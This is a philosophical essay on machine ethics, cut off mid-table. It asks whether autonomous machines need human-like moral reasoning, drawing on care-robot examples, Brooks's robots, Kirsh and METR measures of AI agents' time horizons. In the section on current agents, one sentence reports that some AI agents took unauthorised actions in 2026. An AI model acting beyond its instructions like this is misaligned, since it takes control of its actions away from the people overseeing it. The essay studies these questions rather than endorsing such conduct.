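# Does Capable Autonomous Decision-Making in Machines Require Human-Like Reasoning?

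## The claim and the argument for it

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could take moral considerations into account when they act. Its main concern is autonomous decision-making, choosing and carrying out actions without a human deciding each case. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little autonomy, and a robot that looked after a sick person overnight would have much more. Some writers in the field have argued that a machine with much autonomy among people needs moral competence, the capacity to recognise what matters morally in a situation and to decide and act accordingly. They hold that moral competence requires a high level of artificial intelligence, and that intelligence of that level has to reason much as humans do.

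### A refused medicine

A robot in an assisted-living home brings a resident her medicine, and she refuses to take it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or call a doctor. If it gives up at once, she may come to harm. If it keeps pressing her, or calls a doctor too soon, it overrides an adult's decision about her own body.

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built a simple version of this robot and described it in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). An overseer, normally a physician, enters when the medicine is due, what harm or loss of benefit could result from missing it, and how soon. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each of its options satisfies or violates the duties to benefit the patient, to prevent harm and to respect her autonomy. A principle then determines which duty takes priority. A machine-learning program, not the Andersons,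 derived this principle from cases in which humans had already judged what was right. The principle has the robot challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

The Andersons had foreseen the refusal. They assumed that the patient was a competent adult, and they gave the robot only a few possible actions. But suppose the resident says the pills made her dizzy yesterday and she nearly fell, or her visiting daughter says the doctor stopped the prescription this morning. The overseer's figures don't account for either remark. A good nurse would see that the dizziness changes the balance of harms and that the daughter's remark calls for a quick check with the doctor.

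The conclusion that the robot has to think like the nurse combines three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The intelligence claim is that deciding such cases well takes a lot of intelligence. The robot has to understand the remark about dizziness and predict what will happen if the resident skips a dose or takes one. To make that prediction, it needs a world model, which is information inside a system that the system can use to predict how actions will affect its surroundings.

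The human-likeness claim is that deciding such cases well requires human-like reasoning. Reasoning is drawing a conclusion from information or commitments because they support it. A system's reasoning can resemble human reasoning in its results, its steps, its mechanism or the experience of doing it. Having that experience would require phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the system.

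The possibility claim is that human-like reasoning can occur in a machine. The most discussed candidates today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many of them write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer and often reads like a person thinking aloud.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A machine might need great intelligence but reason in a way very unlike a person, which would make the intelligence claim true and the human-likeness claim false. If deciding well required human-like reasoning and no machine could have it, the sensible policy would be to keep machines away from such decisions. Proof that some language model reasons as people do would establish the possibility claim, but it would not show that a care robot needs to reason that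 way.

### Where the argument comes from

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz made the best-known case for human-like moral reasoning in robots in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017). He argued that AI systems in human settings must meet human normative expectations or risk causing harm, and that no existing cognitive architecture (the design that joins a system's perception, memory and action) had even rudimentary moral competence. He defines moral competence as the ability to judge situations by moral principles and make sound decisions, but does not specify how a system must make those judgments.

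Scheutz makes the demand for human-likeness in a separate sentence of the article, which Schmiljun (2019) quotes in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*. Scheutz writes that robots need "mechanisms analogous to humans" because human societies are open and unpredictable, and that they have to be explicit ethical agents that represent, learn and reason with norms and values "in much the same way humans do".

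"Explicit ethical agent" is the philosopher James Moor's term for a machine that represents moral principles or norms and uses them to decide. An implicit ethical agent behaves safely because its designers built in the safe behaviour, such as stopping when someone steps in front of it. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor describes explicit agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". His description does not mention resemblance to humans.

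Scheutz's earlier papers give more of the reasoning, though their wording varies. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle write that if a robot were to model human behaviour, it would need empathy and the ability to justify itself as well as ethical reasoning. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016), Scheutz called for a decision process that "at least in part, mimics what humans tend to do". He also made a much stronger claim in that chapter, that robots that resolve moral situations in human-like ways are the only means of minimising harm, short of a ban on autonomous robots. Scheutz concedes there that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of, and he takes this as a reason to start work on robots and people in parallel. It is also a reason for caution about the stronger claim, since nobody can show that a process is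 indispensable before knowing what the process is.

Schmiljun uses the 2017 sentence to connect robots with the psychologist Georg Lind's theory of human moral competence. Lind defines moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts on the basis of inner principles, through deliberation and discussion instead of violence and deceit. Schmiljun thinks Scheutz's requirement fits this definition, and he proposes Lind's theory as a framework for robots in place of the separate components into which Scheutz and his colleague Bertram Malle divide moral competence. He admits that a theory made for human beings may be hard to transfer to robots, and he considers moral competence unnecessary and inefficient for an autonomous vacuum cleaner. Scheutz uses a vacuum cleaner to illustrate the opposite worry. In his example, a cat jumps on the idle machine, the machine starts up, and the cat sprains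 its ankle leaping off. The vacuum cleaner cannot register the harm, so it cannot learn from it.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Scheutz nor Schmiljun numbers his premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. Autonomous machines that work among people meet situations their designers did not foresee.
2. Handling these situations well requires strong moral competence.
3. Strong moral competence requires reasoning about moral reasons, beyond following built-in rules.
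4. Reasoning of that quality must resemble human reasoning.

Therefore, autonomous machines that work well among people require human-like reasoning.

A machine has strong moral competence if its moral competence extends to situations nobody foresaw (the range condition) and the machine makes its decisions because of the moral reasons that bear on them (the grounds condition).

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Scheutz argues for it on the grounds that the world is "open", in that new people, objects and events keep turning up, and people use robots in ways no designer imagined. Letting the robot learn on the job does not restore the designers' control, because they then know even less about what it will do. The Andersons agree that anticipating every decision would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

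Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. If "handling these situations well" means doing acceptable things in them, the range condition follows almost immediately, but the grounds condition does not. A robot might do the right thing for the dizzy resident through a process that had nothing to do with the moral reasons. It would then have moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable outputs by whatever process. Scheutz's own concern is to reduce harm, and the resident's safety this morning depends on what the robot does. To establish the grounds condition from that concern, a defender of the argument has to show that a machine that ignores the reasons will eventually go wrong in cases nobody foresaw.

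For premise 3, Scheutz works through a series of repairs to a robot whose rule is "in situation S, do A", where A is wrong in S. The designers can add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check. The robot may then do nothing, which may also be wrong, so they add inaction to the list and have the robot take the best remaining action. But in some situations every option is on the list. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, its own numerical score for how good an action is, but that score leaves out how much worse one moral wrong is than another. If the designers include this in the score, the robot may still not know how much harm each action would do, and finding out may itself endanger someone. It might wait for help beside a badly injured person because carrying him to hospital would use too much energy. It may also have no time for the calculation.

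The series shows that short lists of instructions fail, but not that rules in general fail. "Produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain" is a rule that designers could build in, and it applies to every situation, foreseen or not. Scheutz mainly objects that a robot will lack the numbers and the time to apply such broad rules. He also mentions the view that some rights hold regardless of the utilities. So either "built-in rules" in premise 3 means rules tied to particular kinds of situation, or the premise needs further support.

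Some of that support comes from a second care robot, in Scheutz and Malle. Its patient wakes in severe pain and asks for a painkiller that the robot knows to be harmless in this case. The robot has a duty to keep the pain as low as possible. It also has to get a remote supervisor's permission before it gives any medicine, and the connection is down. Scheutz and Malle state the problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where OA means that A is obligatory and ◇A that A is physically possible. A moral dilemma has the form

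OA, OB, ¬◇(A ∧ B)

which describes two obligatory actions that the robot cannot carry out together. Now add two principles: obligations to do A and to do B make up an obligation to do both, and "ought" implies "can" (OA → ◇A). From these it follows that ◇(A ∧ B), which contradicts the third formula. Anyone who accepts both principles has to give up one of the obligations.

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could resolve the conflict by reasoning that it has no obligation to obtain permission, because it cannot reach the supervisor, and that it may then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission. That last step does not follow, because the robot can still obey the ban by giving nothing. Whether the ban should yield to the patient's pain depends on the ban's purpose, which the formulas do not include. The example supports premise 3 well, because the robot has explicit rules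 and can draw inferences from them, but still needs to know the reasons behind them.

The Andersons would avoid some of these difficulties by barring machines from making autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This is a serious alternative to building a more human robot, and it works as long as a human is available. But when the connection is down, the robot has already tried to hand the decision over, and it can't avoid deciding by withholding the painkiller, because that is also a decision.

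Premise 4 has the weakest support of the four. Scheutz reaches it largely by elimination. He argues that simple rules and utility calculations fail in dilemmas, while people handle them by weighing obligations and values, often with the help of empathy, so a robot should do at least part of what people do. But ruling out two methods does not show that the human method is the only one left, and Scheutz himself notes that people often disagree about what to do in a dilemma. *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents*, which presents Scheutz's argument to students, argues from unforeseen situations to reasoning with explicit principles without mentioning human-likeness.

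Two further considerations support it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) observe that no human community can exist without norms, and they expect the same of communities that include machines. They conclude that researchers must understand and formalise how norms work in the human mind. This is sensible advice on where to look for a design, even if quite different designs would also work. Schmiljun raises the second consideration in reply to Ewa Nowak's proposal that a robot test its decisions by Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could will as universal law. He argues that people are not purely rational, so a purely rational robot would keep coming into conflict with them. He grants in a footnote that this objection is "probably only half correct". At most it shows that a robot has to understand how people think. The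 Andersons consider it very possible that a machine could perceive human emotions and include them in its calculations without having any itself.

### Keeping "requires" and "reasoning" fixed

The four premises support the conclusion only if two words keep their meaning from start to finish.

"Requires" can express two kinds of necessity. A conceptual necessity follows from what a notion means. Repaying a loan requires having borrowed something, for example, because that is part of what repaying is. A practical necessity arises from real limits, as when a waiter who takes forty orders needs a notepad only because his memory is limited. If a requirement on machines is conceptual, no possible machine could do without it. If it is practical, it holds for any machine that people can build with real limits on memory, data and time.

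Whatever is true of all possible machines is true of all the machines people can build, but not the reverse. So if any premise is only a practical necessity, the conclusion is too, however strong the other premises are. Premise 3 is close to a conceptual truth, since the grounds condition already refers to deciding because of moral reasons. Premises 2 and 4, as Scheutz defends them, rest on missing information, short deadlines and the shortcomings of the methods he knew. On that evidence, the argument could establish at most that the robots people can build need human-like reasoning, not that every possible machine does. Even the practical conclusion could fail if engineers found a method that Scheutz had not considered.

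"Reasoning" is harder to use in a single sense. In the broad sense, reasoning is drawing a conclusion from information or commitments because they support it. In a narrower sense, it is what the nurse does when she deliberates step by step, imagines how the resident feels and prepares to explain herself to the doctor. If the word is read narrowly, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 3 contains the whole dispute, because it then claims that only deliberation like the nurse's will do. If the word is read broadly, premise 3 is plausible, but a defender of premise 4 must show that everything that moves from moral considerations to a well-supported conclusion does so in a human way, and must specify in which respect. Someone who reads premise 3 broadly and premise 4 narrowly will find both easy to accept, but the premises read that way don't support the conclusion.

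The Andersons' robot shows how different the two senses of reasoning can be. It uses a principle that ranks three duties to get from the state of those duties to an action. This is arguably reasoning in the broad sense, but the robot does it with arithmetic that no nurse goes through. The robot is not a counterexample to premise 4, because it fails the range condition when it mishandles the case of the dizzy resident. A defender of premise 4 could argue that the machine would have to reason more like a nurse as the range of situations grew, but would then need to explain why.

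## How much intelligence autonomous decision-making needs

Premise 1 is that machines working among people encounter situations their designers did not foresee. People who infer the intelligence claim from this premise often also assume that a machine must be intelligent to act on its own. Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "autonomy", which has at least three senses.

### Three senses of autonomy

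Operational autonomy, the sense used so far, means acting without a human deciding each case. A thermostat has a minimal form of it, because it compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, for years, with nobody present. An autopilot measures how far the aircraft has drifted from its heading and altitude and moves the control surfaces to reduce the error. An insect finds food and escapes predators, and a human adult runs a household. All four act without supervision, though they differ enormously in intelligence, so operational autonomy by itself requires very little intelligence. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use a similarly low standard, counting a system as autonomous if it can change its state without outside interaction. A thermostat might not count as autonomous if autonomy requires choosing, but if choosing means weighing alternatives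 intelligently, then autonomy needs intelligence by definition.

Goal autonomy is setting or revising one's own goals. The thermostat has none, because the householder sets the temperature. An autopilot may work out intermediate targets, such as the altitude to reach by a certain point, but the crew choose the destination. The insect is harder to classify, because it switches from feeding to fleeing when a predator approaches but can't reconsider how much feeding matters. A human adult can reconsider her goals, for example when she gives up a career to look after a parent. A system can set its own goals without intelligence, since a program could draw a new one at random every morning. Revising a goal for a reason takes much more intelligence, because the system has to represent the goal as something it could drop, compare it with others and predict where each would lead.

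Kantian autonomy means acting on a law one gives oneself. Nowak, who would like machines to have a version of it, describes autonomy as rational control over one's own judgments and decisions, so that they follow principles instead of chance or outside authority. She leaves open whether this requires free will. The thermostat and the autopilot follow laws that engineers gave them. Nowak quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that even instinctive action is autonomous in a way, because the animal moves by the laws of its own nature. That would give the insect a minimal kind of Kantian autonomy. But the insect can't ask whether its law is a good one, whereas an adult about to break a promise can ask whether she could will that everyone do the same. This requires understanding principles as principles, which takes a lot of intelligence.

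Nowak also raises the worry that something designed by others cannot be autonomous. Taken strictly, this would rule out people too, since parents and teachers gave every adult her first principles. A better test is whether the machine could later examine and reject the principles it was given.

The care robot needs only operational autonomy. It can be alone with the resident at night without giving itself laws, and nobody wants it to reconsider whether her health is worth protecting. If its job requires intelligence, that must be because of the work and the surroundings.

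### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that acting well in the real world takes far less reasoning than most AI researchers assumed. Robots of the time typically sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to plan a series of actions, and then carried out the plan. Brooks thought the modelling and planning were slow, fragile and mostly unnecessary, because a robot can usually look again when it needs a fact about the world. His companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), argued that the design of ordinary computers had shaped how AI researchers pictured thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

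His alternative, the subsumption architecture, has no central planner. The designer builds the robot in layers, starting with the simplest behaviour:

1. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. In Brooks's first robot of this kind, it read a ring of sonar sensors, stopped the robot if something was directly ahead and turned it away from nearby objects. The designer tests this layer in a real room until it works.
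2. The second layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new direction every ten seconds or so. The first layer keeps running underneath, so the robot wanders without collisions.
3. The third layer looks for distant places and steers towards them, overriding the wandering while it does so.

Each layer consists of finite-state machines, simple devices with a few internal states that move from one state to another when a signal arrives. The layers run at the same time. A higher layer controls a lower one by replacing a signal entering one of the lower layer's machines or blocking a signal leaving one. If the higher layer has nothing to do, the lower layers keep running.

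*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) describes how such a robot might collect drink cans. The part that moves the hand takes over as soon as the camera image stops shifting and a streak of red appears. Nothing in the robot represents a can or the goal of collecting one. The robot looks purposeful because its designer has tied each action to a signal that usually appears when that action is appropriate.

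Brooks allowed partial models of the world but rejected traditional symbolic schemes and explicit representations of goals. Some critics thought he had ruled out all internal representation, a criticism he called invalid in a passage that Jordanous quotes in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

Herbert, a robot that Brooks's group built to fetch drink cans, was unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the whole job without a fault. Engineers who added control layers to such robots found that the upper layers interfered with the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force them to redesign everything.

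Even so, these robots are good evidence against the assumption that autonomy requires intelligence. They used almost no reasoning to move around rooms that nobody had prepared for them. They also met unforeseen situations, because no designer had told them where the chairs would be. This novelty was harmless because the right response to a chair is the same wherever it stands. Premise 1 supports the intelligence claim only when something new in the situation changes what the machine should do.

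### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh accepts that a great deal of activity can do without concepts, but he doubts the estimate, which he attributes to Brooks and his fellow roboticists, that 97% of human activity can. He argues that the tasks a creature can manage by perception alone are those in which what it can perceive from where it stands is enough to determine a good next move. A jigsaw puzzle is one example. A piece that fits stays correct and never prevents another from being placed correctly, so the player doesn't have to look ahead.

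Many everyday tasks are different. Kirsh lists five kinds that need knowledge from memory or reasoning:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers;
- seeing a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as in taking advice or following a new recipe;
- solving problems, such as working out how much paper will wrap a parcel;
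- creative activity, including much of the use of language.

The case of the refused medicine falls under at least three of these headings. The robot has to predict what the resident will do, the harm from a missed dose would come later, and the daughter's report is about a decision the doctor made, which no sensor in the room could detect.

Another of Kirsh's examples is closer to morality. A child may hold back from hitting a dog because she knows it would hurt the dog. She can't see a dog's capacity to feel pain, but she infers it from her concept of a dog as a living thing. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to find what different situations have in common and to combine it with other such common features, including in imagined situations.

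Kirsh also considers a household robot that makes midnight snacks. A robot in Brooks's style could store each want as a level of charge and act on the strongest, so that it fetches a drink once thirst exceeds hunger. Kirsh calls this "the refrigerator model of desire". It works for two or three wants, but people also care about taste, diet and comfort, and will skip breakfast for a better lunch. No short, fixed ranking of these wants gives the right answer every time, so the robot has to weigh them, which requires representing them. Duties also have to be weighed, which is why the Andersons' robot needed a principle for ranking its three duties.

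Kirsh's claims are about practical necessity. He repeatedly argues that it is "hard to see" how a robot without concepts could cope, and that designers would find it impossibly difficult to build one. He grants that a designer could work out the answers in advance and compile them into the machine, although the store of answers would be vast, and that a system might have concepts without any language-like symbols inside it. His reply therefore supports the intelligence claim but neither strengthens nor weakens the human-likeness claim.

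### Why a list of rules runs out

Simple counting shows how vast that store of answers would be. Suppose a designer describes the care robot's situations by yes-or-no features, such as whether the resident is awake, whether she has eaten and whether she has a visitor. If any combination of the features can occur, n of them give

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

different situations. Ten features give 1,024, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. A designer who wrote one rule every second, without sleeping, would need 34 years for thirty features and about 35,000 years for forty.

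A single rule can cover many situations. "If there is smoke, raise the alarm" mentions one feature and covers half of all the combinations. In general, a rule that mentions m of the n yes-or-no features covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ situations, so 2ᵐ such rules can cover everything. If only three features ever matter, eight rules are enough, however many other features there are. The number of rules grows towards 2ⁿ as m grows towards n, so writing them all becomes impractical only when the right action depends on many features together. Moral situations often seem to be like this. For example, dizziness is a reason for a patient to skip a pill, unless the pill treats dizziness and she has not already taken one today.

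A designer can also replace the list with a formula. A weighted sum of thirty features needs only thirty weights, and a rule to maximise pleasure over pain is shorter still. But to apply the formula, the robot needs the facts and predictions that Scheutz expected it to lack. Kirsh makes a similar point about grasping. A table that matched every combination of shape, hardness, smoothness and weight with a grip would be enormously complex, so it makes more sense for the robot to estimate an object's centre of mass and texture and compute the grip. The designer can store fewer answers by giving the machine the ability to work them out, which is much of what people mean by intelligence.

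A formula doesn't help with features that nobody listed. Suppose the robot registers thirty features and the doctor's decision to stop the prescription isn't one of them. The robot can't distinguish two mornings that differ only in that decision, so it will act the same way on both (or choose with the same odds, if its program includes randomness). If the right actions differ, no rule or formula over the thirty features can reliably give the right one on both mornings. The robot has to be able to take in a new kind of fact, for instance by understanding what the daughter tells it.

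The same problem arises when a manufacturer tries to guarantee safety. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) imagine a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the manufacturer could enumerate everything in the environment and every computation the robot might make, it could prove that the robot would never push the child down the stairs. In an open environment, the manufacturer can only offer a theory predicting that the robot will generally avoid doing so. They add that the most important norms are too vague and dependent on context to be much use to an agent that can't reason about how to apply them.

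But they also describe an alternative, which is to label the floor cleaner as unable to reason about toddlers and require someone to supervise it. Designers can sometimes avoid the need for such reasoning by closing the environment. A lift carries people with no operator because the shaft, the doors and a weight sensor prevent most surprises, and stopping is usually an acceptable response to the rest. So premise 1 is false of some machines that work among people. It is much harder to avoid in a care home, where residents change their minds, visitors bring news, and doing nothing can cause harm.

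### How autonomous AI agents are now

Most of today's AI agents are language models that use software tools in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. They work in software environments more often than physical ones. Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, that operating systems and databases were real environments too, and that researchers could study complete agents in them without building robots.

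The best-known measure of what these agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, relying on estimates for some tasks. An agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

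P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β measures how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

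In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take people that long about half the time. The estimate is shaky, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

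Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

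METR published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

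Figures from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

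Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using company data like OpenAI's, that forecasts built on METR's measure greatly overestimate the length of real research task an agent can manage. The gap between the forecasts and the company data is real, but part of it may come from how METR times its tasks. The people it hires come to each task with little background, so they probably take longer than a company's own researchers would. Two hours of work for an OpenAI researcher might take one of METR's contractors most of a day. On either measure, agents now have considerable operational autonomy in software but use it unreliably.

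### What task length leaves out

As METR explains, a 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. So the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, just as a thermostat that runs unattended for ten years doesn't have a ten-year horizon.

The measure provides little evidence about goal autonomy, because the instructions set the goal of each task. An agent that spends hours debugging a complex system has to set intermediate goals and drop them when a fix exposes a new problem. That is some evidence that it can revise its means, but not evidence about whether it could revise its ends. In practice, people still choose the ends. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's researchers continue to provide the direction, supervision and judgement. Infobae's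 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was told something similar at Anthropic, where research was said to advance mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. These reports describe how companies use their agents, which may differ from what the agents could do if left to choose. Some agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, but an agent can overstep its instructions by choosing bad means as well as by pursuing a goal of its own.

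Task length is no guide to Kantian autonomy. An agent that completes tasks only because its training rewarded completing them could get the same score as one that had examined and adopted the principle of doing its work well. METR's test with philosophical arguments comes a little closer to measuring this autonomy, since giving oneself a law requires judging the reasons for it. But a system could grade such arguments perfectly without acting on any of them.

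Task length is also a poor measure of difficulty in the situations premise 1 describes. METR makes most of its tasks self-contained and well specified so that it can score them automatically, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. A nurse might deal with the resident's refusal in two minutes, which would make it one of the shorter tasks on METR's scale. The hard part is noticing that a remark about dizziness matters, and the time a person takes to respond doesn't measure that.

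## What moral competence consists of

A morally competent nurse can notice that a remark about dizziness matters. She also knows what people in a care home expect of each other, decides whether to press a resident or leave her alone, and can explain her decision to the doctor afterwards. According to premise 2, a machine needs strong moral competence to handle unforeseen situations well. How much intelligence that takes depends on which of the nurse's abilities the machine needs and how many kinds of situation they have to cover.

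### Five components

In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into five components: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. The list describes what ordinary people expect of one another, and they don't claim that it defines "true" moral competence.

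A robot can store norms with almost no intelligence. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action A in a context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. One notation they suggest is D(A, C), where D runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). Any computer could hold a long table of such values. If two norms conflict, the robot can compare how strongly the community demands each and break the weaker one.

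It is much harder for the robot to know which context it is in. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. A robot that mistakes its context will therefore apply mostly the wrong norms. To recognise a context, it must work out who is present, in what role, and what they are doing together. Malle and colleagues thought the artificial agents of 2019 could not do this. They expected a robot confined to a nursing home to do better, because its designers could give it reliable signs of the few contexts it was likely to meet.

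Moral vocabulary includes words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "thief") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgive"). A program can store and sort these words without understanding them. Schmiljun (2017), in *Robot Morality*, asks why a robot needs human words at all when binary code is more precise, and how anyone could guarantee that it would use them as people do. The care robot could probably bring a pill without any moral words, but it would need to understand them if a nurse said it had been unfair to the resident.

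Moral cognition includes detecting violations and judging who is to blame for them. Malle and Scheutz thought a program could detect many violations from single words such as "shot", which nearly always indicates a serious one. Blame also depends on what the person caused, intended and could have done differently. In one of their examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, which about 75% of people judge to be intentional. The judgement becomes firmer if she was homeless and needed a shirt, and it reverses if she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room. Malle and Scheutz suggest a program could pick up on phrases like "needed a shirt" and "forgot to take it off". But if Sharon forgot her purse and took the shirt anyway, a program that looked only for "forgot" would excuse her. To judge such cases reliably, a program has to work out what Sharon believed and wanted,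 which takes far more intelligence than matching words.

Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgements require emotion, but they think a robot may have to show some concern when it expresses such judgements. A machine could upset people if it calmly announced that a man deserved a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face.

Malle and Scheutz treat moral decision-making as ordinary decision-making constrained by norms. The robot represents the problem, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and settles on an action that it can still revise. They don't think it needs free will in any metaphysical sense, or empathy. LaChat argued that a moral robot must be able to feel others' pain. Malle and Scheutz reply that feeling someone's pain matters because it usually leads people to reduce it, and that few people would object to a robot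 that reduced pain by some other means, such as paying careful attention to people's emotional states.

Communication can be the most demanding component. A robot that breaks a norm intentionally has to give its reasons. If it breaks one by accident, it has to explain what caused the accident and how it could have prevented it. Malle and Scheutz expect that simulating the actions the robot could have taken instead will be extremely hard unless designers limit what it has to consider.

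Each component is therefore fairly easy to build for a narrow setting and becomes harder to build as situations become more varied. Malle and Scheutz thought that the AI of their time could manage the norms of a setting as limited as elderly home care.

### Aspects or components

The simpler versions are only useful if a machine can be partly competent, and Lind's theory casts doubt on that. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind includes in moral competence both the ability to resolve conflicts through discussion and the ability to judge and act according to one's own moral principles. Nowak (2016), in *What Is Moral Competence and Why Promote It?*, describes moral competence as a cognitive skill that psychologists can measure, particularly with Lind's Moral Competence Test.

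For Lind, this skill is one aspect of a person's moral self. The other is moral orientation, the kind of principle the person prefers to act on. One nurse might refuse to lie to patients because she is afraid of losing her job, another because the hospital's rules forbid it, and a third because she thinks everyone has a right to the truth. Their orientations differ, but each nurse's competence is how consistently and discerningly she applies her own as the situation changes. A section of Lind's book on moral education is headed "Aspects, not components". He means roughly that we can distinguish the two but not separate them, as with the pitch and loudness of a note.

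Schmiljun uses this idea against Malle and Scheutz, objecting that they treat decision-making, cognition and communication as things an engineer could change at will or leave out. If these three are inseparable, the objection supports the intelligence claim, because a robot would have either the whole capacity or none of it. A simple machine could then not be even partly competent.

In a 2017 article, Schmiljun reads Malle as requiring all five components before anyone can call a robot morally competent, but Malle and Scheutz say explicitly that an entity can be partially competent. They point out that young children can detect a number of norm violations but often have difficulty building norms into their own plans. They do, however, consider norms and vocabulary prerequisites for the other components.

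Schmiljun's objection is stronger when applied to communication. To explain its decisions truthfully, a robot has to draw on the process that produced them, so an engineer can't simply add the explanations afterwards.

Lind's two aspects, moral orientation and moral competence, are easier to separate in machines than in people. Lind (2014), in *Edukacja moralna. Teoria dwuaspektowa*, holds that people already have moral orientations and only their competence needs fostering. A robot has neither until someone supplies them. If an engineer reversed the priority of two duties in the Andersons' care robot and changed nothing else, the robot would have a different orientation but the same skill in applying it. A system must have principles before anyone can measure how consistently it applies them, but installing them takes little intelligence. Most of the intelligence goes into applying them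 to varied situations, which the range condition covers.

### Four machines in two schemes

If a machine can be partly competent, it helps to know which part it has. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) distinguishes four kinds of agent. The lowest kind, ethical-impact agents, affect people for good or ill, whether or not anyone designed them with ethics in mind. Next are implicit ethical agents, which are safe by design, and explicit ones, which decide by moral principles. The highest kind, full ethical agents, also have consciousness, intentionality (states that are about something, as beliefs are) and free will.

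Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen instead use two scales, one for autonomy and one for ethical sensitivity, which is how far a system responds to morally relevant facts. A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. They call it operational morality when the sensitivity comes entirely from the design, as with a child safety lock, and functional morality when the machine itself can assess moral challenges and respond to them.

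Four machines show how the schemes differ. MedEthEx, a program by the Andersons, takes a health-care worker's answers about a patient who has refused treatment and advises whether to accept the refusal. EthEl is the system in the Andersons' care robot.

| Machine | Moor's kind | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Ethical-impact agent | None | None |
| Autopilot | Implicit ethical agent | High | Little or none |
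| MedEthEx | Explicit ethical agent | Very low | High, for one kind of dilemma |
| EthEl | Explicit ethical agent | Moderate | High, for one kind of dilemma |

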